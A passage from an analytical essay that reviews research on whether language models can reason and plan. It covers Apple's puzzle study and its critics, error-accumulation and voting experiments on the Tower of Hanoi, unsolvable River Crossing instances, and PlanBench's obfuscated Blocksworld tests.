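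LeCun's argument assumes that a model can't recover from an error. This assumption fits thinking tokens poorly, because a reasoning model can correct itself before it answers. Apple's own results also count against applying the argument to every token. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models wrote far more tokens than their standard counterparts and were more accurate.

The assumption is more accurate for the final list of moves, where one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. Even there, a model can sometimes recover from a legal but unhelpful move, because Apple accepted solutions that were longer than necessary.

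Errors are also not independent. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a correct plan to carry out, earlier mistakes still made later ones more likely. This can't explain a low exact-match score by itself, because the first mistake already makes the answer wrong. It could matter if mistakes in a model's thinking lead to mistakes in its answer, though the effect appeared mainly in standard models.

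### What the temperature-zero test rules out

At temperature 1, which Apple used for its main experiments, the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, so it occasionally picks an unlikely, wrong one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token.

Some critics suggested that these unlucky picks caused the collapse on long lists of moves. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero. It collapsed at eight disks, one disk sooner than with random sampling. On Blocksworld it collapsed at four blocks. With sampling, it had solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and had not collapsed until 30 blocks.

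R1 failed some puzzles even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. Unlucky picks therefore don't fully explain its failures, and on Blocksworld some randomness clearly helped.

The result at eight disks adds less evidence than it seems to. There is only one standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle for each number of disks, and at temperature zero the same prompt should produce nearly the same response every time. R1's failure therefore counts as little more than one failed attempt, at a puzzle it failed 82% of the time anyway.

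The test also doesn't rule out small errors in carrying out a correct plan. A model's most probable token can be wrong, so a system with no randomness can still make a mistake every 150 moves.

### Where the first error occurs

Claude got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If the error rate per move were the same for every puzzle size, the first error would typically come at about the same point in both puzzles.

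Claude's earlier failure on the 12-disk puzzle is more surprising than Shojaee and colleagues point out, because the 10-disk and 12-disk solutions begin with the same moves. To move 12 disks to the third peg, the solver must first move 11 to the second peg, and to do that must first move 10 to the third. The shortest 12-disk solution therefore starts with the entire 10-disk solution. Claude got further through these same moves in the 10-disk puzzle, so their difficulty can't explain why it failed sooner with 12 disks.

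Chance might explain the pattern. With a constant error rate, the position of the first error varies so much that one response could easily fail at move 50 and another at move 100. A twofold difference between averages of 25 responses would be much less likely, perhaps one chance in 50. But Shojaee and colleagues say that models "sometimes" show the pattern, which makes it hard to judge whether chance is the explanation.

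If the difference is real, the error rate is not the same for all sizes. That doesn't show that Claude applied its strategy inconsistently, because with 12 disks it had more to keep track of. The simulator also adds some uncertainty, since it records the first illegal move, and a legal but wrong move could have come earlier.

According to the paper's appendix, the standard models sometimes got further before their first error than the reasoning models did when the puzzle had eight or more disks. This is also hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning failed.

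### Errors that build up to a threshold

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a different explanation for why accuracy falls so sharply. The explanation starts from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. On a simple repetitive task, only a few earlier tokens matter at each step. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that models also give a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors add up as the text gets longer. The model writes a wrong token only when the total error passes a threshold.

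For a task of length c, their formula is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures how noisy the model's attention is, and q is roughly the number of plausible wrong alternatives. Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which covers only part of the same integral. The formula gives the probability that q random errors, squared and added together, stay below the threshold when the typical size of each error grows in proportion to c.

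They tested it on eight tasks, including reversing lists, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, with R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each task length and model.

For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves of a 10-disk solution. They gave the disks random labels, so that a model could not recite a memorized answer, and supplied a rule for finding each move. The model writes the move's number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, identifies the disk. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. Its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

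Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. According to the fitted formula, the success rate falls to one half at about 37 moves for R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares R1's fitted curve with a product rule chosen to match it at 37 moves.

| Moves requested | Threshold formula | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 100% | 83% |
| 20 | 97% | 69% |
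| 37 | 51% | 51% |
| 80 | 7% | 23% |

The success rate predicted by the threshold formula stays high for longer and then falls faster. That shape could also describe Claude's results in the Apple study, though Raju and Netrapalli did not test Claude. With R1's value of q, a curve that gives 95% success at 31 moves gives less than 1% at 255.

Their explanation also reverses part of LeCun's argument. Each time a model picks a token, it discards any internal error too small to change the choice. Writing one token at a time therefore corrects small errors, though it also creates opportunities for large ones.

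Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The best evidence is that the models had a complete rule to follow and still failed. The close fit between the formula and the data is weaker evidence, because Raju and Netrapalli chose new values of r and q for each task and model, and a version in which errors grow more slowly with length fits about equally well. Other causes could also produce a similar curve.

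They did test the proposed cause more directly in one case, by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit carried a tag showing its place. Flash then did better than the more capable Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This is good evidence that the model had been losing track of digits, though it covers only one task and one model.

The formula failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition. It worked again when the researchers made Pro follow a fixed procedure. They suspect Pro had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, Pro was applying its strategies inconsistently, much as Apple's researchers had said Claude did.

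R1 did far worse on the relabeled puzzle than on Apple's. If its fitted curve holds at 255 moves, R1 would get all of them right about 0.2% of the time, compared with 18.2% on Apple's eight-disk puzzle. Familiar labels may have helped R1 recall the solution in Apple's test, or the binary rule may be harder to carry out. Either way, a single error rate can't describe how well R1 handles the Tower of Hanoi.

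### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, a team from the consulting firm Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small standard model, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that every move was correct.

Their system asked for one move at a time:

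1. It gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position that would result.
2. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It collected more replies until one answer had three more votes than any other.
4. It passed the winning position to a new request, which contained none of the earlier text.

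Voting makes an enormous difference when errors are rare and independent. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the system waits for a lead of k votes. The probability that the right answer wins is

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With k = 1 this is p, and a model that is right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of getting through a million moves. With k = 3 its chance is 99.9%. A model that is right 99% of the time has only a 34% chance with k = 3, but a 99% chance with k = 4. The number of votes needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

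Errors were close enough to independent for voting to work. When the researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long replies helped, because replies over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

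Meyerson and colleagues also found that when they gave a model one position at a time, its error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. This suggests that the rising error rate in Apple's experiment came from having to produce a long solution in one response, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet might behave differently from the models they tested.

The result seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle a few moves at a time and still failed at around eight disks. The results probably differ because Meyerson's team supplied a strategy that works from any point in the solution and used voting to remove occasional errors.

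An outside program kept track of the position, counted the votes and rejected suspicious replies, so GPT-4.1-mini did not have to do any of the things that make a long solution difficult. It also didn't have to find a strategy. The experiment shows that a model can be reliable enough on each move for a larger system to solve the puzzle, which is evidence against the idea that the collapse reflects a limit on what systems built from language models can do. It doesn't show that the model could solve the puzzle alone.

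Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how models execute a strategy and left how models discover one to future work. But they also write that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" to build superintelligent systems. Results from one puzzle with a known rule for every move can't support that claim.

### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting can't help if a model makes the same mistake every time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that models do this on Checker Jumping. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort, and reasoning versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They gave the models a strategy and usually ran each test 25 or 50 times.

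On Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. On Checker Jumping, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 had error rates near zero on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. These hard moves appeared with 12 checkers of each color for o4-mini and with 15 for GPT-5.2.

The effect of voting depends heavily on whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated. The invented example below uses a puzzle with 13 checkers of each color, which takes 195 moves. The average error rate is 1% in both columns.

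| | 1% error on every move | All errors on four moves (49% each) |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 14% | 7% |
| Voting until one answer leads by three | over 99.9% | 8% |

If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, extra votes make the result worse.

Most of the mistakes were copying errors. The models usually chose a good move but wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave a red checker out of a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue checker to a row of blue ones. Numbering the checkers individually might prevent this, but Pushkin and Abbé did not try it. On the Tower of Hanoi, where each disk already has a number, the main error was choosing the wrong move.

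Different models also had high error rates on different moves, so the puzzle was not the only source of difficulty. A single model's error rate on a move also depended on where the model started. GPT-5.2 got one move right 50% of the time when it started from the position just before that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

Pushkin and Abbé used this to build a better system. It first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they disagree, it asks the model for eight moves from the current position and from the previous one, discards replies that contradict the moves already made, and takes a vote among the rest.

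With this system, o4-mini solved 56% of the puzzles with 12 checkers of each color and 76% of those with 13, whereas voting on isolated moves had failed beyond 11. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each color and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The models in Apple's study were already collapsing on Checker Jumping puzzles that took 24 moves.

The comparison favors the newer models, which had a strategy and a system that checked their work. GPT-5.2 also used about 43.5 million tokens for each solution with 17 checkers of each color, or roughly 135,000 per move. These scores therefore don't show how well it would do in a single response, which Apple required. Pushkin and Abbé found that asking for one move at a time generally worked better than asking for the whole solution, which suggests that long single responses remained a weakness.

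The paper goes too far in claiming that larger models do not naturally become reliable on long tasks. It bases this mainly on a 2023 study of other tasks, and in its own experiment the hard moves appeared later for GPT-5.2 than for o4-mini.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) also included the Tower of Hanoi in a test of 101 models, limiting the puzzle's size so that answers would fit. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest group of tasks, but that group contains ten kinds of problem, so the average doesn't show how well the model did on the Tower of Hanoi.

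### Failures that come too early

Small errors can't explain every collapse in the Apple study. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, and a model that gets one move in 150 wrong would solve it 93% of the time. The models almost always failed, typically making their first illegal move around move four. A model would have to get at least a quarter of its moves wrong to succeed less than 4% of the time. An error rate that high suggests the models could not find a solution or did not apply the rules correctly.

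The evidence from Checker Jumping is less clear. With four checkers of each color, the puzzle takes 24 moves, so near-zero success implies an error rate of around 13% or more per move. Shojaee and colleagues supplied an algorithm for this puzzle, and it did not help, but the algorithm is a search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move is correct, so following it by hand could take many more steps than the solution itself.

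Pushkin and Abbé told their models how to recognize and avoid positions that lead to a dead end, and asked for only one move at a time. The models got well beyond 24 moves, which suggests that finding the right path was a large part of the difficulty in Apple's version. A direct test would be to give Apple's original models the same instructions and have them answer in a single response.

Execution errors are therefore a good explanation for the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, if the error rate can rise as the solution gets longer. They explain only part of the failure on Checker Jumping. None of these later experiments included River Crossing, and its three-pair version remains better evidence of a reasoning failure than the much longer Tower of Hanoi.

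## Puzzles without a solution and instructions that did not match the scoring

Apple's researchers made their clearest mistake in the River Crossing puzzle. An actor may not be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Under this rule, the puzzle has no solution for some combinations of N actor-agent pairs and a boat that holds k people.

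### Which crossings are possible

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the condition. A boat for four or more can bring any number of pairs across. With a smaller boat, the puzzle has a solution only if

N ≤ 2k − 1

The puzzle can be solved for at most three pairs with a boat for two and at most five with a boat for three. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, found the same limits when they checked the puzzle for a new benchmark. They also confirmed that a boat for four works for up to ten pairs.

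The reason a boat for three fails with six pairs is that the rule allows only three kinds of position. All the agents can be on the starting bank, or all of them can be on the far bank. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank has only whole pairs. The boat can't carry six agents at once, so the group has to pass through a position with pairs on both banks:

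1. The crossing that first splits up the agents takes at most three of them. It leaves at least three pairs on the starting bank, and the boat is now on the far side.
2. Someone has to bring the boat back. The only safe choices are one whole pair, or all the agents on the far bank, which undoes the split. If a pair returns, there are at least four pairs on the starting bank.
3. The next crossing can take one pair, which leads back to the position after step 1, or all the agents still on the starting bank. There are at least four of them, and the boat holds three.

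With five pairs, step 1 can leave two pairs behind. The returning pair makes three, and their three agents just fit in the boat.

The table applies the condition to Apple's puzzles.

| Pairs | Boat holds | Crossings in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 6 or more | 3 | no solution |

The four-pair puzzle has a shorter solution than the three-pair one because its boat is larger, so the number of pairs (N) is a poor measure of difficulty here even when the puzzle has a solution.

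### Impossible puzzles that counted as failures

Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so all their puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible. This may have been an oversight, because an appendix to an earlier version of the paper gives five pairs as the limit for that boat.

The simulator accepted an answer only if everyone reached the far bank. A model that proved the puzzle had no solution would therefore get zero, the same score as a model that broke the rules on its first crossing.

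Lawsen wrote that models received zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems," but he doesn't quote a response in which a model did so. His one quoted model output is from the Tower of Hanoi, and both of Apple's sample transcripts are of solvable puzzles. Apple's filter may also have removed any response that declared the puzzle impossible without listing moves.

The models may well have written out faulty solutions without noticing that the puzzles were impossible, which would be a real failure. Impossible puzzles could be a good test of this if the researchers gave credit for saying that no solution exists.

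The mistake affected the evidence from thinking tokens as well as the accuracy scores. Apple's team took the drop in thinking tokens on larger puzzles as a sign of a limit on reasoning, but it is hard to say how much thinking is appropriate for a puzzle with no solution.

### Apple's correction

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the River Crossing analysis to puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their finding stands because the models mostly fail from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. They don't mention in their response that the puzzles they removed had no solution.

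The blogger msukhareva had made the same defense in *On Illusion of Thinking*, while criticizing both sides. The post calls the impossible puzzles the paper's biggest weakness but notes that accuracy had already crashed at three pairs.

This is a good answer to the claim that impossible puzzles caused the collapse. The puzzles with three, four and five pairs are all solvable, so the models' failures on them need another explanation.

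The correction still weakens the paper considerably. Only four sizes remain, and the boat's capacity changes between the second and third. Two pairs is the only size at which accuracy had not yet collapsed, and Apple's instructions already contained a solution for it. So the corrected experiment shows that the models failed some short puzzles, but it does little to measure how accuracy changes as a puzzle gets harder, which was the purpose of the study.

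The two-pair transcript suggests that applying the safety rule was part of the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice rejected a position because it thought an actor's agent was missing, when the agent was on the same bank as the actor. The rule is easy to get wrong, and Apple's own note on Claude's illegal move gives the wrong bank.

### Why 100 pairs can be easier than five

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and slightly modified versions of Apple's prompts. They tested 2 to 100 pairs with boats that held two, three or four people, and ran each combination ten times. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It succeeded least often, and used the most tokens, with four and especially five pairs and a three-person boat.

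A boat that holds four makes the puzzle easy because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. This takes 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs.

With a boat for three, the same method makes no progress, because the boat has room for only one whole pair and that pair has to bring it back. The solver must separate actors from their agents, and every solution for five pairs includes a bottleneck in which three agents cross, one pair returns and three agents cross again.

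The number of options is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Mannem and colleagues count up to 175 boatloads with five pairs, of which only 30 are safe on the first crossing. With 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, there are about 66 million possible first boatloads, but a solver who knows the ferry method doesn't have to search through them.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues overstate their result when they write that such large puzzles would challenge even human solvers. A person who noticed the method would find the 100-pair puzzle tedious rather than hard. In explaining the difficulty, they also mistakenly write that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have a broader range of solutions, although by their own condition these puzzles have none.

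They present River Crossing as a former weakness that became one of the model's most reliable strengths once the impossible puzzles were removed. But they also added a four-person boat, which Apple had not used, and all the successes with more than five pairs depend on it. Of the four solvable sizes in Apple's study, Gemini solved two and three pairs easily but struggled with four and five.

The three-pair puzzle is the closest comparison. The models Apple tested almost always failed it, whereas Gemini solved it easily. This is good evidence against a barrier common to all reasoning models in 2025. It doesn't refute Apple's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and o3-mini, because one model can fail a puzzle that another solves. Gemini may also have recognized a familiar puzzle under its new names. Ten runs per combination also leave a wide margin of error, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi test.

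Gemini's results also show that the number of moves can't fully explain the model's failures. Gemini had failed at the 255-move Tower of Hanoi, even a few moves at a time, but it could write 197 crossings correctly when they followed a simple repeating pattern.

### Later tests

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) included River Crossing among the nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet again, along with newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report that accuracy fell sharply, often by more than 50%, once puzzles passed a certain difficulty.

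That figure describes the nine puzzles in general, so it isn't evidence about River Crossing in particular. The study's River Crossing puzzles are also worth checking, because Utsho and colleagues explain when their water-jug puzzles have a solution but give no such condition for River Crossing. Their checking program passes an answer only if everyone gets across, so an impossible puzzle would count as a failure for the model, as it did in Apple's study.

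They also assume that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But the product rule, which they themselves use for long River Crossing solutions, predicts a steep drop even at a constant error rate.

Mannem and colleagues trained two small language models, with 60 million and 124 million parameters, to predict each position in a solution from the one before. Neither model solved any River Crossing puzzles, even of the sizes used in training. The researchers attribute this to the safety rule, which requires checking everyone's position at every step. That may be right for these models, but they are thousands of times smaller than R1 and have no thinking phase, so their failure is weak evidence about reasoning models.

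A more informative rerun would give the models Apple originally tested and current ones the solvable puzzles under unfamiliar names. It could also include some impossible puzzles and credit the models for recognizing that they are impossible.

### The shortest solution or any solution

Lawsen also found that Apple's Blocksworld prompt specified "the minimum sequence of moves," but the simulator accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal.

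Apple's four-block puzzle shows the difference. It starts with B on top of A, D on top of C, and one empty position. The goal is a single stack with D at the bottom, then B, C and A, in the position where A and B started. The shortest solution takes seven moves:

1. Put B on D.
2. Put A in the empty position.
3. Put B on A.
4. Move D, B, C and A, in that order, to the first position.

A solver who begins by putting B in the empty position and A on top of it can still finish in eight moves. Both answers get full marks, although only the seven-move answer follows the prompt.

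Finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding any solution. Lawsen points out that finding the shortest Blocksworld solution is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. He cites a 2001 paper by Slaney and Thiébaux, which showed that a solver can find a nearly shortest solution in time proportional to the number of blocks.

Those results don't carry over directly to Apple's version. In standard Blocksworld, the table has room for every block, so a solver can spread them all out and then build the goal. Apple's puzzle has only three positions, which rules that method out. The three positions also limit a solver to six possible moves at a time, whereas Lawsen's comparison of the puzzles assumes that the number of possible moves grows with the square of the number of blocks.

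The mismatch is still a flaw, but it probably had a limited effect on the accuracy scores, since longer solutions got full marks. A model could have lost marks if it used up its tokens looking for a shorter solution, or if it replaced a correct answer with a shorter one that didn't work. Lawsen offers no evidence that either happened.

The prompt's wording matters more for Apple's claim that the models overthink. Shojaee and colleagues considered it wasteful for a model to keep exploring after finding a correct solution. But the Blocksworld prompt asked for the shortest solution, so a model that had found one with eight moves had good reason to look for one with seven.

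In its Checker Jumping prompt, Apple also asked for the minimum number of moves, but this made no difference because every complete solution has the same number. Checkers can't move backward, and each red checker has to pass each blue one exactly once, with one jumping over the other.

The revised paper omits the word "minimum" from the Blocksworld prompt, although the main text still describes the goal as finding the smallest number of moves. Unless Apple's team reran the experiment, the scores still come from models that were told to find the shortest solution.

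## The evidence that language models could not plan

Blocksworld was a standard exercise in planning research long before Apple used it. In *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) used it as the basis for a set of language model tests, which they later named PlanBench. The puzzles had only three to five blocks and never needed more than 16 actions, so the token limits that complicate Apple's results hardly matter here.

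### What counts as a plan

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The state is a list of facts. Each action has conditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which add some facts to the list and delete others:

new state = (old state − deleted facts) + added facts

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's conditions hold when it is performed and the goal holds at the end. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the standard formal notation. A search program called a classical planner can then look for a plan, and a separate program called VAL can check any proposed plan step by step, so nobody has to judge whether it looks sensible.

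In PlanBench's Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time, and the table has room for every block. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. It can pick up a block only if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty. Picking up the block deletes those three facts and adds the fact that the hand is holding it.

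Suppose block C is on top of A, and B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. As Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) explains, the computer scientist Gerald Sussman used this puzzle to show why planning requires sophisticated algorithms. A solver who starts by putting A on B has to take it off again, because B can't move onto C with A on top of it. A solver who starts by putting B on C also has to undo that move, because A is then buried under both blocks.

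The table gives a working plan. Its last column gives the same plan in Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the test that replaces the names with unrelated words.

| Step | Ordinary names | Blocks afterwards | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | C in hand, A and B on the table | feast C from A |
| 2 | put down C | all three on the table | succumb C |
| 3 | pick up B | B in hand | attack B |
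| 4 | stack B on C | B on C | overcome B from C |
| 5 | pick up A | A in hand | attack A |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B on C | overcome A from B |

The facts have new names too. "C is on A" becomes "object C craves object A", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block on the table is a "planet object". The rules connecting them are the same, so a classical planner handles both versions equally well.

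### What PlanBench measured

The first version of PlanBench had seven kinds of test, including finding a plan, finding an optimal plan, predicting the result of a series of actions, and replanning after an unexpected change. A later version also tested whether models could check plans. Kambhampati told The Next Web, a technology news site, that Blocksworld was only an illustration and that the same tests would work with other planning problems.

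Most of the debate has been about the test that asked models to find a plan. Software generated the problems and translated them into English. Each prompt explained the rules, usually gave one solved example, and asked for a plan. The software then translated the answer back into formal notation for checking. Any valid plan counted, even if it was longer than necessary. In one sample, GPT-4 got credit for a six-action plan where four would have been enough.

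The 2022 paper reported results only for the base version of GPT-3, which was already two years old. Valmeekam and colleagues named Google's PaLM as the leading model of the time. In the next study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested several OpenAI models on 600 Blocksworld problems and on two obfuscated versions of them, one with misleading words and one with random strings. These are the scores with one solved example in the prompt.

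| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| InstructGPT-3 | 6.8% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| InstructGPT-3.5 | 9.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |

On Logistics, a problem about moving packages by truck and airplane, GPT-4 solved 14% of 200 problems with an example and 7.5% without one.

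In their abstract, Valmeekam and colleagues give GPT-4's average success rate as about 12%. That matches the plain average of its eight scores on English prompts, which cover ordinary Blocksworld, Logistics and the two obfuscated versions, each with and without an example. Four of those eight scores are for obfuscated puzzles, so a reader who saw only the abstract could easily underestimate how well GPT-4 did on ordinary ones.

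Even so, GPT-4 did poorly, failing two thirds of the time. The researchers gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan. The sample is small, but the true rate for people is very probably above 60%. GPT-4 was not even reliably spreading out the blocks and then building the goal, which would solve every one of these puzzles.

Small errors accumulating over long solutions can't be the main reason GPT-4 failed, because the plans are short and it was not consistently better on the shortest ones. The researchers also rechecked its plans under looser rules, which ignored the conditions each action requires and the facts it deletes. About 39% of the plans still missed the goal. Those plans left out a necessary step, which a mistake in the order of the steps would not explain.

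Two of the study's other results are less damaging to the models than Valmeekam and colleagues suggest. After they trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved problems, it solved 122 of the 600 test problems, or about 20%. They describe this as a "limited impact", but the same model had solved only six with an example in its prompt. They also took problems that InstructGPT-3 had solved, changed the example in the prompt, and found that accuracy fell, which they saw as a sign of pattern matching. But a test that uses only problems the model got right can't show an improvement, so some drop was likely if the model's successes were partly luck.

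### Why the researchers changed the names

Drew McDermott introduced obfuscated problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on knowledge of a particular subject. Valmeekam and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, using block-stacking problems and obfuscated versions that replaced the usual terms with unrelated words such as "crave". The web contains a lot of text about stacking blocks but very little that uses the substitute terms, so a model that relies on remembered text should do much worse on the obfuscated version. A model that works from the stated rules should do about equally well on both.

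GPT-4 did much worse. Without a worked example, it solved 210 of the ordinary problems, one of the problems with misleading words, and none of those with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes were "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning".

The drop is strong evidence that GPT-4 depended on the names, but weaker evidence that it was only retrieving, because obfuscation also makes the instructions harder to follow. The substituted words have distracting meanings, and phrases such as "overcome object from another object" are barely grammatical. In comments on eggsyntax's post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the obfuscated problems would be much harder for people too. eggsyntax agreed that the wording was needlessly cryptic, but thought clearer wording might or might not help the models. Valmeekam's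 team tested people only on the ordinary version, so their study can't show how much of the drop is specific to language models.

GPT-4's scores give some support to this objection. On the version with misleading words, one solved example raised its score from 1 problem out of 600 to 26. An example that also explained the state before and after each action raised it to 54. On ordinary Blocksworld, the same kinds of help made almost no difference, with scores of 210, 206 and 214. So GPT-4 probably failed partly because it had trouble understanding and tracking the strange rules. The rise from 26 to 54 is unlikely to be due to chance, although Valmeekam and colleagues write that this chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to write out its reasoning, did not significantly improve performance. GPT-4 still failed 91% of the problems, a poor result for a model given the full rules and an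 explained example.

Some critics thought even the ordinary puzzles were badly worded. Kambhampati gave *The New York Times* a puzzle with the same starting position and goal as the example above, but with a rule against moving C. The rule makes the puzzle impossible, since A is underneath C. Violet Hour, a commenter on eggsyntax's post, found the wording needlessly hard to parse and laid it out more clearly. Claude 3 Opus seemed to have no trouble with the clearer version, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less reliable.

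eggsyntax replied that Opus had also done fine with Kambhampati's original wording. The puzzle was therefore a poor example of something that models of the time couldn't do, but it was also poor evidence that rewording rescues them. Opus's answer had a flaw as well. It correctly said that the task was impossible, but it claimed that B couldn't go on top of C unless C moved, which is false.

Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of PlanBench's ordinary problems (35%) in English but only 106 when the same problems were in PDDL. Since a change of format can halve the score, 35% isn't a precise measure of GPT-4's ability. But when the problems used misleading words, GPT-4 solved fewer than 5% in either format unless the prompt included an example that explained each step, so format doesn't explain why it did worse on them.

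### Approximate retrieval

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) offers an explanation for these results. Kambhampati calls language models "n-gram models on steroids", after an older kind of program that predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. In his account, they do "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns exactly what someone stored in it, whereas a language model rebuilds likely text one word at a time and mixes its sources. This makes it good at suggesting ideas but bad at guaranteeing that they are right. He compares testing whether a model can reason to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round, which now mainly tests whether they have seen the question before.

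Kambhampati also distinguishes knowing about planning from being able to make a plan that works. A model can list sensible steps for a wedding, but nobody uses a program to check whether one step interferes with another. He argues that many papers reporting successful planning used tasks in which the steps rarely interfere, or had a person correct the model until it got the answer. He likens the second case to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people nearby. This useful criticism explains how his group and others could reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

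The n-gram comparison is less convincing because it describes only a model's input and output, not how the model gets from one to the other. A program that searched for a complete plan before choosing each word would also predict the next word from the earlier ones.

The retrieval theory is also hard to test in some cases. Kambhampati allows that more training on planning problems might improve the models' guesses, but says this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. If every improvement counts as better retrieval, no score on familiar puzzles could prove him wrong. Newly disguised puzzles avoid this problem because the theory predicts that models will fail on them, so a model that did well would be good evidence against it.

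Kambhampati softened one phrase when he revised the essay. In an earlier version for Communications of the ACM, he ended by saying there was no need to ascribe "fake" reasoning and planning capabilities to language models. In the later version, he called them "questionable".

### Asking a model to check its own plans

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, so a model that plans badly might still improve by criticizing its own attempts. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, summarize their group's tests of this idea. One used graph coloring, which means coloring a set of points so that no two linked points share a color. GPT-4 was no better at checking colorings than at producing them. Its results got worse when it criticized its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and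 ended up with a wrong one. The group found similar results for planning.

They also report that chain-of-thought prompts and ReAct, a method that has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, were largely ineffective for planning.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot verify plans", and therefore can't improve by training on plans they have checked themselves. The experiments they describe in detail are about GPT-4, so the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. They also name a possible exception, saying there is no reason to expect useful criticism from a model unless its training included "corrections data", meaning examples of mistakes and how to fix them. Developers could supply such data, so the failure of self-checking in 2023 was weak evidence about models with different training.

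### Pairing a model with a verifier

Kambhampati and colleagues did not want people to give up on using language models for planning. They proposed a system called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and other programs judge them:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. One or more verifiers check it. For a problem in PDDL, VAL can do this.
3. If the plan fails, a controller turns the verifiers' objections into a new prompt.
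4. The model tries again, until a plan passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

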